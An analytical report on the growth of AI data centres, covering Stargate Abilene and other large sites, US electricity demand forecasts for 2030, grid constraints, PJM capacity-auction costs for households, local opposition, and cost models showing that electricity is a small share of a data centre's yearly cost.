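Builders expected to finish Abilene by the end of 2026 and most of the others by the end of 2028. Lordstown, which is mainly a server factory, had no completion date. On-site gas lets a developer avoid the queue for a grid connection, though it probably costs more. The developers' announced power figures do not all measure the same thing. Vantage gave 1.4 GW of IT power for its Shackelford County site, and the researchers raised this to 2 GW to allow for cooling in the Texas summer.

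OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW. It dropped the expansion early in 2026 and said the capacity would go to other locations, although Gizmodo blamed trouble with the financing. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 MW site with the same builder, Crusoe, so the industry lost little or no capacity from OpenAI's decision.

*Abilene* is also a good test of how much an outside observer can know. In April, Epoch AI first estimated that 0.6 GW was operating there, about four buildings' worth. Oracle wrote on 22 April that 200 MW of computing was operational, enough for only two buildings, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to 0.3 GW the next day. The third and fourth buildings had looked complete from above since late March, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two, which was one clue that they were not yet working.

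The November update to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives the site 824 MW of IT power, or 103 MW for each of its eight buildings. To convert this to facility power, the researchers compared six sources, whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. That gives about 1.18 GW for all eight, close to the planned 1.2 GW. Oracle has confirmed only six of the buildings. Clay Magouyrk, an Oracle executive, told investors on 10 September that the company had delivered six with 618 MW of IT power, which is about 0.88 GW of facility power. Epoch AI inferred that the last two opened in early November, because an earlier building had taken seven months to get from a similar stage to full operation.

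### Secured, under construction and operating

On 29 April 2026, six days after the correction, OpenAI announced that it had passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States. At that point Abilene was the only Stargate site in operation, with 0.3 GW. The two figures can both be right because capacity can be secured before it is in operation.

Capacity is *secured* when a company has signed for it, even if construction has not begun. OpenAI did not define the word in April, but its next big agreement shows how much can remain unsettled. A project is *under construction* once builders have started clearing land, which is roughly when Epoch AI will consider adding it to the database. It is *operating* when the chips are running, but Epoch AI notes that some companies give the date when a site first draws power and others the date when its computers come online.

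In April, OpenAI had secured more than 10 GW. Stargate's builders were working on sites planned for about 9.6 GW, and 3% of that capacity was running. The share had risen to about 12% by November, if the last two buildings at Abilene are open. OpenAI also uses data centres outside Stargate, including Microsoft's, and had 1.9 GW in total at the end of 2025.

The 10 GW campus that OpenAI leased in August will be built on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI (2026) gave its size as about 8 GW of IT power, which is consistent with a 10 GW total if the rest of the site adds 25%. The first 800 MW should be ready in 2028 and the rest by 2032. The project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. OpenAI will start paying only when finished capacity becomes available. According to Newsday, the Department of Energy expects up to 10 GW of new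 generation there, including 9.2 GW from natural gas.

If the April total did not already include Ohio, OpenAI has now secured around 20 GW. Satellite images and permits suggest that about a twentieth of that has been built at Stargate sites so far. Roofed buildings are a much better guide to power demand in 2027 or 2028 than leases are.

### How fast the largest sites are growing

By late November 2026 the largest AI data centre in the world was Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI ranks the top five as follows. The last row, for Huawei's site at Horinger in China, comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

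| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

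Since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, as Epoch AI reported in September. The record for compute has doubled every seven months, according to a June analysis by Epoch AI. To turn a doubling time of *m* months into yearly growth, raise 2 to the power of 12 ÷ *m*:

power: 2^(12 ÷ 10) ≈ 2.3 times a year

compute: 2^(12 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.3 times a year

efficiency: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4, or about 40% more compute per watt each year

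In the raw data, the largest site in September 2024 was Colossus 1, SpaceX's older site, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now has almost 15 times as many, which also works out to growth of about 3.3 times a year.

The 40% matches the recent improvement in leading AI chips, but this isn't independent confirmation. For most sites, the researchers estimate power first and then calculate compute from the efficiency of the chips the owner probably bought, so the figures already include the chip trend. The fit also uses only ten record-holders. When the researchers randomly varied the data within the likely errors, most estimates of compute growth fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. With power growing 2.3 times a year, that range allows anything from no gain in efficiency to a doubling every year.

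These trends still help test the forecasts for training runs. The power of the largest sites is growing at a rate near the bottom of EPRI and Epoch AI's range of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. Training compute has grown 4.2 times a year, faster than the 3.3 times a year for compute at the largest site, but runs have also been getting 26% longer each year. Since 3.3 × 1.26 is about 4.2, longer runs can explain the whole difference, although developers may not have devoted the largest sites to single runs.

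OpenAI said in its April post that it had trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. With two buildings working, the site could have supplied at most 0.3 GW. The forecast's middle rate gives about 0.26 GW for the largest training run in early 2026, so the forecast was close if OpenAI used most of the site.

Growth may be slower for the next year. In June Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected compute to return to the trend by early 2028, as Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana and the developer QTS's campus at Cedar Rapids are completed. Planned power capacity appears to fall short of the trend. The largest project in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. That is 1.8 times the present record after about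 18 months, whereas doubling every ten months would give 3.5 times.

Even so, Fairwater would have around 2.7 GW of facility power, and the middle forecast for the largest training run at that date is a little over 2 GW, so one site would be enough if a developer could use nearly all of it. The middle forecast for 2030 is 9 GW, and no single site now under construction comes close. A run of that size would need either several linked campuses or rapid progress in Ohio.

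### How long a site takes

Epoch AI (2025) concluded that builders can bring a gigawatt-scale data centre into use in two years or less. Its estimates for individual sites ranged from 1 to 3.6 years between the start of construction and the first gigawatt of facility power. The start dates are fairly reliable, because cleared land is easy to see and free satellite images arrive every few days, weather permitting. The opening dates involve more guesswork. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which leaves time to install the racks and networks.

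Workers started clearing land at Abilene at the end of May 2024. The first building was fully operational 16 months later, and the whole site passed 1 GW of facility power after about 29 months, if the November estimate is right. A year earlier, Epoch AI had expected the site to pass 1 GW in July 2026, so it was roughly four months late, a small delay for a project of this size. But construction was far slower than the pace Altman described in *Abundant Intelligence*, with a factory producing a site as big as Abilene about every eight days.

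Short build times help explain why forecasts from satellite evidence reach only two or three years ahead. A site that will open in 2029 may still be farmland. Companies can also stop work on a well-advanced site. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025, but the campus is now on course to become the largest in the database.

### Horinger and the shortage of chips in China

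Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has taken longer to build than Abilene and is much smaller. Builders started in October 2023, opened the first building in June 2025 and had 170 MW of IT power in operation by August 2026. The Chinese authorities publish less about such projects than American counties do, so the researchers looked in satellite images for signs that the buildings were in use. They found parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers, and coloured smears where cooling fans were spinning.

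When Epoch AI published its study of the site on 6 November, Horinger had 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. The estimate for Colossus 2 has since risen, so the share is now between 5% and 6%. Horinger has 14% of Colossus 2's power, because its older Huawei Ascend chips need about two and a half times as much electricity for the same compute.

Epoch AI projects 351 MW at Horinger by early 2028, including a building with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of these chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia. The chips would run models for users rather than train them, and DeepSeek eventually wants a gigawatt-scale site. Its schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Under the assumptions in the Horinger projection, 160,000 of the new chips would equal about 78,000 H100s and need about 280 MW. One building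 at Abilene has more compute and uses about 100 MW.

### Chips waiting for power

Amazon, by contrast, was storing new Nvidia servers in warehouses because their intended data centres had room for more racks but not enough power to run them, according to a Business Insider report of 20 October 2026 based on internal documents and a recording of a staff meeting. *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, by Long Yue (龙玥), gives the fullest account of the report. Amazon expected to take in about $5 billion of these racks in August and about $3 billion in each month after that. It used to pay for equipment only after installation. Under a new process called "Early Rack Receipt", it takes ownership before the racks reach a data centre, so that competitors cannot get them first.

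A spokesperson for Amazon said that keeping hardware near a site until the power is ready is normal and "best practice". Sterling (2026), in *Bubble or Boom?*, points out that outsiders don't know how many racks are in storage or how long they have waited. The dollar figures count the racks that pass through the warehouses, however long they stay, and a rack that waits two weeks matters much less than one that waits a year. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost around $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so $5 billion of racks would need about 190 MW, nearly as much as two buildings at Abilene.

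Chips in a warehouse count towards the 30 GW estimate because Amazon has bought them, but they add nothing to operating capacity. Satellite images can also lead to an overestimate of operating capacity, because a finished building without enough power looks much like a working one from above.

According to the research firm Cleanview, Amazon has 13.9 GW of data centres of all kinds operating in the United States and another 44 GW in development. Its engineers keep an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk", which tracks transmission bottlenecks and contracts under which Amazon could lose its place on the grid if a project misses a deadline. Labour is also short, and in West Texas the company is paying for housing so that plumbers and electricians can live near the site for the two or three years the work takes. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs its AI infrastructure, told staff that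 in 2023 Amazon's cloud division had promised the chief executive that the capacity shortage would end by 2027. The company now expects demand to exceed its capacity that year as well.

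## Electricity forecasts and grid records: whether power will be plentiful and cheap

Amazon can afford the servers in its warehouses but cannot yet plug all of them in, so a shortage of power already limits AI at some sites. Altman expects energy to become abundant in the 2030s for the whole economy, not only for AI. AI companies might get all the power they want but not cheaply, or they might get it cheaply while other people's bills rise. Each outcome needs separate evidence, but all of them depend on how much electricity data centres will use.

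### Demand in 2030

*Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, EPRI, February 2026) estimates that US data centres of all kinds used 177 to 192 TWh in 2024, or 4% to 5% of the country's electricity. Its scenarios project 380 to 790 TWh in 2030, or 9% to 17%. AI accounts for only 15% to 25% of current data-centre use, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), but its share is rising quickly.

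The range is wide because nobody knows how many planned data centres will open. EPRI sorts projects by stage and assumes that a different share of each group will be running by 2030:

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

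Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory base their forecast on equipment instead of building projects. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, they use forecasts of chip and server shipments to estimate how many machines will be switched on, multiply the number of each type by its average power, and add cooling and other overheads. Their central estimate of US data centers' electricity use in 2030 is 649 TWh, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

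BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, forecast American data-centre demand in two ways in mid-2026. Based on the projects it considered likely to go ahead, it forecast 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035, according to Utility Dive (2026). Its forecast based on expected deliveries of AI chips was 42 GW higher for 2030.

*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, projects that data centres' worldwide electricity use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of global electricity demand. The agency's November figure was roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

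### Why the forecasts differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the units. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh equals a constant 74 GW, but Smith and colleagues convert it to 148 GW of grid connections because data centres use only about half of the grid capacity they request. BloombergNEF's 118 GW is around 12% of American electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). Berkeley Lab's share is 11.8%, so the two forecasts are close in energy even though their headline figures differ by 30 GW.

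Percentages can also mislead, because the forecasts use different totals for national demand. EPRI's figures imply that the whole country will use between 4,200 and 4,650 TWh in 2030. Berkeley Lab uses a forecast of about 5,500 TWh from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the grid. That total implies that demand outside data centres will grow by 24% in six years, although all American demand grew by 0.8% a year from 2019 to 2024. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the IEA expects the entire country to add a little over 420 TWh in five years, while Berkeley Lab expects data centres alone to add 457 TWh in six. On EPRI's totals, Berkeley Lab's forecast of 649 TWh for data centres would be 14% or 15% of the country's electricity.

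The Berkeley Lab and IEA forecasts conflict. If Berkeley Lab is right, American data centres will use about two-thirds of the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use worldwide. In early 2025 the IEA used a similar method and got about 430 TWh for the United States, but it had older shipment data. The IEA also expects shortages to slow construction. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, but the IEA expects their use to triple by 2030, which is only about 25% growth a year. One reason for the slower growth is a shortage of the memory that AI chips need, which the IEA expects to last until at least the end of 2027. Berkeley Lab does not model limits on grid power.

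Berkeley Lab's assumptions could make its estimate too high or too low. Its data count every custom AI chip in the world, including Google's, as being in the United States, because nobody publishes how many go elsewhere. Cutting chip shipments by 15%, partly to allow for this, lowers the 2030 figure to 578 TWh. Assumptions about how heavily servers are used and how much power they draw when idle have a larger effect. The central case assumes that servers answering users' requests run at 20% of their computing capacity and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30% increases estimated demand to 782 TWh with no extra chips.

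Forecasts from AI researchers are higher still. In 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI forecast 120 to 140 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2030, which would use 630 to 980 TWh that year if data centres draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. The top of that range would leave almost nothing in the IEA's total for email, video and ordinary cloud computing. The additions Dylan Patel expects by the end of 2029, at least 240 GW, would alone use more than 1,200 TWh a year at 60%. The IEA's figure and Patel's could both hold only if shortages of power or memory were severe.

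### Earlier forecasts that were much too high

Critics of these forecasts can cite an earlier overestimate. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in a Forbes article, *Dig more coal — the PCs are coming*, that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity. They thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to take half of the grid's output within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and others at Berkeley Lab then measured the equipment and found that computers, office machines and networks together used about 3%. Lovins (2025) recalls that the coal industry used a similar prediction for 2020 to argue for many more coal-fired power stations.

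The best evidence on what happened next is *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, published by Masanet and colleagues in Science in 2020. It estimates that data centres worldwide used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6%. Over the same period the amount of computing rose by 550%, or about 26% a year, but the energy needed for each unit of computing fell by about 20% a year, so the two almost cancelled out. Companies had moved their work from underused servers on their own premises to large cloud data centres, which ran more jobs on each machine and used much less power for cooling.

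Some of those savings were available only once. A site that cuts its facility power from twice its IT power to 1.2 times saves 40%. Eliminating all remaining cooling and losses would save only another 17%. But chips have kept improving, and AI chips now do about 40% more work per watt each year, a faster gain than the overall improvement in the 2010s. Demand has changed more. If AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 while their chips became 40% more efficient, they did about twice as much computing as the year before.

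American data centres used 58 TWh of electricity in 2014 and 176 TWh in 2023, according to Berkeley Lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Masanet and Koomey, two of the leading critics of earlier exaggerated claims about data centres' electricity use, helped write the report.

Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who has argued for efficiency since the 1970s, still expects companies to overbuild. He thinks that AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples each year and that the surge in construction risks wasting hundreds of billions of dollars. The IEA finds even faster gains, with the energy needed for a given AI task recently falling at least tenfold a year. It also finds that replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year. However, video generation, long reasoning and agents can use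 hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple query, so efficiency will restrain demand only if people stop finding more energy-intensive tasks for AI.

Tom Wilson, an EPRI author, told E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* that a much more efficient server would have to spread very quickly to affect demand much before 2028. Recent forecasts have mostly been too low. BloombergNEF found 16% more American capacity at the end of 2025 than it had predicted. S&P Global (2026) counted 64.4 GW of grid power supplied to American data centres, including cryptocurrency miners, in 2025; it had forecast 58 GW.

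### Duplicate requests

Lists of planned data centres contain a lot of double counting. A developer that wants one site may ask several utilities for a connection and build wherever it gets power first. Some developers ask for power before they have a tenant, hoping to sell the site. By the end of 2025 the main Texas grid operator had received requests for more than 200 GW from large users, over twice the highest demand it had ever met.

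In 2025 AEP Ohio, a utility with many data centres around Columbus, began to require new data centres to pay for most of the power they reserved, whether or not they used it. Its list of requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many of them had not been serious. EPRI allows for such requests by counting at most 30% of projects in early planning. It also warns that data centres take years to fill up and that their peak demand usually stays well below the announced capacity.

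Forecasts based on chips avoid duplicate requests, because a company can install a chip in only one place. Yet BloombergNEF's chip forecast is higher than its project forecast, and Berkeley Lab's central estimate is higher than EPRI's medium scenario. So speculative requests probably do not explain most of the growth expected by 2030. But chip forecasts for 2030 extend well beyond the orders companies have already placed, so weak revenue could still reduce demand.

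### Whether AI companies can get the power

Data centres have never added more than 7.1 GW to the American grid in a year. BloombergNEF's project forecast would require them to add about 14 GW a year from 2026 to 2030. At the record pace, the country would be 19 GW short in 2035, even counting gas plants built on data-centre sites. Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week is more than seven times the record pace.

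Much of the delay comes from waiting for equipment. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026) reports that lead times for transformers have grown from 24–30 months to four or five years, and that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centres planned for 2026 had been delayed or cancelled. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. GE Vernova, the largest American manufacturer, expected to finish that year with orders and reservations for 80 GW. It planned to make 24 GW a year by 2028, and even at that rate the backlog would take more than three years to fill.

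In most places, generating electricity is less of a problem than delivering it. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot get it to them. Grid companies size power stations and lines for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so a lot of equipment is underused the rest of the time.

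Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated this spare capacity in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They modelled a constant new load in each of 22 grid regions, which together cover about 95% of American peak demand, and calculated how often the new users would have to cut back to keep total demand below the region's existing peak. If the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly energy, the regions could take 76 GW of new load. The cuts would fall in about 85 hours a year, and the users would keep at least half of their power in most of those hours. BloombergNEF expects about 71 GW of growth by 2030, so in principle this would be enough.

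The Duke study left out transmission limits, which may be the main problem at a particular site. Data centres would also have to be able to reliably cut the power they draw from the grid. They could run generators, draw on batteries, delay training or move work to another region. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, which would help. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* argues that AI users would notice only slower and less reliable service at times such as a very hot day. Grid planners usually assume that everything at a site will draw full power at the same time. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, this leads to expensive upgrades and long waits, and large users have no established way to get connected faster by agreeing to cut demand.

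Companies that cannot wait for a grid connection are building their own gas plants. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) compares turbines, piston engines and fuel cells for these plants. An off-grid plant needs spare machines to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand, so it must have more capacity than the data centre needs, by 30% to 70% according to IEA estimates. The agency expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It checked satellite images and found that only about a fifth of the planned American projects had started clearing land or building.

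In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 essay in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* collection, Anson Ho and colleagues argue that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. AI companies can use on-site gas, solar power and flexible demand, and they can afford sources that other users would reject, because electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost.

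A rough calculation supports them. Servers and networks cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $6.9 billion a year when spread over five years at a 10% return. If cooling and losses add 25% to power use, electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour costs about $0.66 billion a year. Paying double for electricity for five years would cost an extra $3.3 billion, about the same as leaving the equipment idle for six months. A company that already owns the chips should therefore pay twice as much for power if that lets it start more than six months earlier.

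AI companies can probably get enough power for several more years of fast growth, though many sites will open late. Paying more cannot shorten every wait, because a company that pays extra for a turbine may only take another buyer's place in the queue. If AI companies outbid everyone else for scarce equipment and electricity, they will get the power they need but make it more expensive for others.

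### What the power will cost them

Lazard, an investment bank, publishes widely used estimates of the cost of new power plants. Except in the last two rows, the following table shows its June 2025 figures for the United States, without subsidies.

| Source | Cost per megawatt-hour | Main limitation before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | $38–78 | Produces about a quarter of its full output on average |
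| Solar with four hours of batteries | $50–131 | Cannot last through the night |
| Efficient gas plant | $48–109 | Turbine shortage and fuel prices |
| New nuclear plant | $141–220 | Construction time |
| Off-grid solar, batteries and backup gas | About $109 | Large area of land |
| Restarted nuclear plant | Probably over $100 | Very few suitable plants |

The off-grid figure comes from *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, in which Baranko and colleagues (2024) designed power systems for data centres. Solar panels and batteries would supply 90% of the energy, and gas generators would supply the rest. This design was somewhat more expensive than an off-grid plant with only gas turbines, which would cost about $86 per megawatt-hour, but it would be easier to build quickly because developers would not have to wait for large turbines.

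Gas provides most of the new supply in EPRI's scenarios, at least under current policies. The 2025 budget law reduced tax credits for wind and solar power, so EPRI now expects data centres to lead to less new wind and solar power than it expected in 2024. Dependence on gas also exposes buyers to wars and shortages. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* reports that the crisis in the Middle East has temporarily raised the cost of generating electricity.

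Nuclear restarts are too small to change the national power supply much. Owners have committed to reopening Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Together they can produce about 2.25 GW, less than twice the power of the Abilene campus. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output from Three Mile Island, which its owner planned to restart in 2027, and Google will buy most of Duane Arnold's from about 2029. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, new nuclear plants and long transmission lines are five to ten years away, while gas turbines and engines are two to five years away.

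Fusion companies have set the most ambitious dates. Helion, in which Altman has invested, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with at least 50 megawatts from 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia for the early 2030s and has sold half of its future output to Google. Neither company had generated electricity for sale when it signed. Even if both plants open on time, they will supply less than half a gigawatt, and first-of-a-kind plants are seldom cheap.

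Solar power and batteries are a better reason to expect cheap energy. According to BloombergNEF, the price of battery packs for large-scale storage fell by 45% in 2025, to $70 per kilowatt-hour. If prices keep falling, solar power and batteries could run data centres in sunny places day and night for less than gas during the 2030s. That would support much of Altman's claim about energy, even without fusion. Until then, AI companies will often pay more than the $60 per megawatt-hour in the earlier example, and they can easily afford to.

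### Household bills

A large new customer can raise or lower everyone's electricity price. Suppose a utility spends $10 billion a year on power stations and wires and sells 100 TWh. It must charge $100 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs. A group of data centres then buys another 10 TWh. The charge falls to $91 if the existing equipment can supply them, but rises to $109 if the utility has to spend another $2 billion a year on new equipment. The utility could avoid that increase for its other customers by charging the data centres for the new equipment.

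National data do not yet show a clear effect of data centres on electricity prices. The average household price rose from about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to about 17 cents in 2025, but general inflation accounts for most of that. In most states, retail prices rose in line with inflation through 2024, according to EPRI (2026). In February 2026 the consultancy Bates White compared states and found no clear relationship between data centres and rising rates. But such a comparison cannot isolate their effect, because developers may choose states where power is already cheap and plentiful.

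The evidence from PJM is much less reassuring. PJM runs the grid for Washington, DC, and 13 states, from New Jersey to parts of Illinois. It had about 16 GW of data-centre demand at the end of 2025, the most of any American region. To make sure it will have enough power stations, PJM holds *capacity auctions*, in which owners promise that their stations will be available in a future year. Nearly all the owners receive the same price, so a shortage raises payments to old stations as well as new ones.

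| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $270 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333 | $16.4 billion |

PJM capped the price in the last two of these auctions, and the price reached the cap in both. In the December 2025 auction, the more recent of the two, PJM bought 6.6 GW less than its reliability standard required. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion, almost half the cost of the last three auctions, to data centres. Part of that was for data centres that had not opened yet. If some of them never open, households will have paid to reserve power that those data centres never use.

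The rise from $29 to $333 adds about $28 a month to the bill of a household that uses three kilowatts at the time of peak demand, if its supplier passes on the full cost. Many households pay less because their utilities own power stations or signed contracts at older prices. Auction prices also make up only part of the bill. But the increase is large enough for people to notice, and PJM's customers had no say in it.

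Higher prices should eventually attract new power stations, which would bring prices down again, but long waits for turbines and grid connections mean this could take most of the decade. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) includes a scenario in which data-centre demand reaches 18% of American generation by 2035, 50% more than in its baseline. Demand would then keep rising while new power stations were being built. Power will be cheap for everyone only if builders add capacity faster than AI companies find uses for it, which they have not done in PJM.

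### Local bans, the 2026 elections and OpenAI's pledge

Residents began to block data centres well before the national parties took up the issue. Local opposition had delayed or stopped at least 16 projects worth $64 billion, according to a count by the research firm Data Center Watch cited in Latitude Media's *As ChatGPT turns three, something is amiss at the AI-energy nexus*. Officials in Georgia, Illinois, Tennessee, Missouri and Idaho were using temporary bans, sometimes before any developer had applied. People objected to lost farmland and environmental effects as well as electricity prices, so cheaper power would not satisfy all of them.

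On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which they supported curbs on data-centre construction. Voters also approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). The ballot measures are clearer evidence than the election result of what voters think about data centres, since people choose a party for many reasons.

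Two days later OpenAI repeated a January promise to pay the full cost of the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need. It added financial guarantees to protect other customers if it delays or cancels a project, and said it would reduce its sites' power use when demand on the grid is high. It also gave up most non-disclosure agreements with local officials and promised to publish its construction plans and expected noise levels before work begins. It will publish separate terms for each site. *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company had started to call data centres "compute campuses".

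OpenAI wants lawmakers to make some of these commitments compulsory for the whole industry. Google made a similar promise on the same day for a $17 billion data centre in Wyoming, and Anthropic had made one in February. Anthropic also offered to estimate and cover the price increases that its demand causes for other customers.

In PJM, a data centre can pay its whole bill and still raise the auction price for millions of households. OpenAI's promise to cut power use at busy times could therefore help them more than its promise to pay for electricity and grid upgrades. PJM buys capacity to cover peak demand, so it could buy less if it could rely on those cuts when deciding how much it needs.

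## Engineering cost models: whether AI can cost as little as its electricity

Electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs, so AI companies can afford to overpay for it. But the smaller that part is, the further the other costs have to fall before AI costs little more than its electricity, which makes Altman's forecast that it will move towards that point harder to meet. Engineers can estimate how far those costs have to fall with a cost model, in which they price everything a data centre needs and convert the prices into a cost per year.

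### What a gigawatt costs to build

In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a large AI data centre cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for the building, cooling, electrical equipment, construction labour and land. Epoch AI now gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. The difference probably comes from the change of unit, not a fall in prices. IT power includes equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI puts it at 1.14 times server power, so the earlier estimate works out to about $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

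The research firm Bernstein counts facility power instead. In late 2025 it put the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt for a site full of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each of which holds 72 Blackwell chips, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors in August 2025 to expect $50–60 billion. Bernstein suspected that his figure assumed later, more expensive chips. Its own estimates have since moved towards his. In June 2026 it estimated $40.5 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell and $47.3 billion for Vera Rubin, the next generation, as Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reported in Chinese.

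Bernstein reckons that the racks use about 78% of a site's power, which makes it possible to put most of these estimates on the same footing:

| Estimate | Published cost per GW | Power counted | Cost per GW of server power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, August 2025 | $50–60 billion | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bernstein, late 2025, Blackwell | $35 billion | Facility | $45 billion |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $44 billion | Servers | $44 billion |
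| Bernstein, June 2026, Blackwell | $40.5 billion | Facility | $52 billion |
| Bernstein, June 2026, Vera Rubin | $47.3 billion | Facility | $61 billion |
| Epoch AI, December 2026 | $38 billion | IT | $43 billion |

The two estimates from 2025 agree to within about $1 billion when converted to the same unit, although their published figures are $9 billion apart. The 2026 estimates differ for reasons other than units. Epoch AI applies one cost per watt to every site because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over the years. If Bernstein is right about Vera Rubin, this method already underestimates the cost of new sites.

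### The yearly cost

Comparing a $38 billion purchase with an annual electricity bill requires converting the purchase price to a yearly cost. Multiplying the price by the capital recovery factor gives that cost, including the investors' return.

In its 2026 cost model, Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. It takes the required return from the average cost of capital in the computer services industry. The factors fit a return of roughly 9% a year, with servers that last about five and a half years and buildings that last about 14. Applied to the current capital costs, they give:

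servers and networks: $26 billion × 0.24 ≈ $6.2 billion a year

buildings and power equipment: $12 billion × 0.13 ≈ $1.6 billion a year

That is $7.8 billion out of a total of about $8.5 billion. Most of the remainder is electricity. Maintenance, site staff, property tax and water add very little.

For electricity, Epoch AI assumes an average price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, based on what industrial customers pay in the states where developers are building. The equipment draws 71% of its rated power on average. Cooling and other losses multiply the total by 1.14, a different ratio from the one above that happens to have the same value. So:

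1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 TWh

7.1 TWh × 8.34 cents per kWh ≈ $0.59 billion

Electricity is therefore about 7% of the yearly cost of owning and running the data centre. That cost would have to fall about fourteenfold to equal today's electricity bill.

A site with as much compute per megawatt as Abilene would cost about 78 cents an hour for each H100-equivalent, including about 5 cents for electricity.

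Bernstein's figures give a similar answer by a different method. Bernstein assumes that a Vera Rubin site draws full power all year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which makes the annual electricity bill $1.3 billion. Annual depreciation is $7.9 billion, which is the site's capital cost divided by six years, with nothing for investors' return. Electricity is then 14% of the combined cost. At Epoch AI's electricity price, it would be between 8% and 9%.

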